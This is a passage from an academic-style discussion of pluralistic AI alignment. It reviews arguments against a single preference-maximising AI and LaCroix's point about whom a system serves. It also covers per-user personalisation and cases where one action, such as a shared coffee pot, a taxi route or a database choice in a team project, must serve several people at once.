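More broadly, they argue against building a single AI system to maximise the combined preferences of humanity. They argue that many values cannot be put on one scale, that no planner could do the calculation, that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that it would concentrate enormous power. They propose many systems instead, each following standards that suit its role and that the affected people have negotiated. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, which is far easier than working out what every other driver wants. The arguments about power and central planning apply much less to an agent that acts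 for ten departments of one company, but the argument about incomparable values applies at any scale.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks for whom a system is aligned and what harm results. A system can have a precisely specified goal and be fully transparent, yet serve one group while harming another. In predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. In his view, institutions have to let such people contest the objective over time, because no technical design can settle it permanently. This criticism applies to any aggregation rule, since a rule counts only the people whose preferences somebody has collected.

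Developers can also build personal assistants by giving a shared model a small set of adjustments for each user, so that Alice gets short answers and Bob gets long ones. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that such models will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each assistant promote its user's interests only within limits that protect everyone else.

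### When one action has to serve everyone

Giving people separate answers works when each answer affects only the people who receive it. In the coffee study, each person could have had a different cup. If an office brews one pot, the agent must again choose one coffee, or one lottery over coffees, for everyone, even if it knows which group each person belongs to.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people who cannot agree can each run their own system with little harm if the systems hardly affect others. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems do affect others, and hope that people will then negotiate at least minimal safety standards. Where no agreement exists, an agent could follow the norms that people would have agreed to. But to work out what Alice and Bob would have agreed to, the agent needs to know what each would give up to avoid a breakdown in negotiations.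 Bargaining rules such as Nash's require the same kind of information.

Agreed norms also leave many choices open. The rules of the road do not determine which of two passengers a shared taxi should drop off first when both want to be first. If it drops the same passenger off first every evening, the other has a fair complaint, even though the taxi has broken no rule.

In a long task, more of the agent's choices affect everyone it works for. An agent that writes software for a team can explain its work differently to each member, but they all get the same program. If the agent picks a database on the first day, later work depends on that choice, and raters who compare two replies at a time never see the consequences. To train the agent on those consequences, developers would need people to compare whole projects, which takes far longer than comparing two replies, so each person would provide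 far fewer comparisons.
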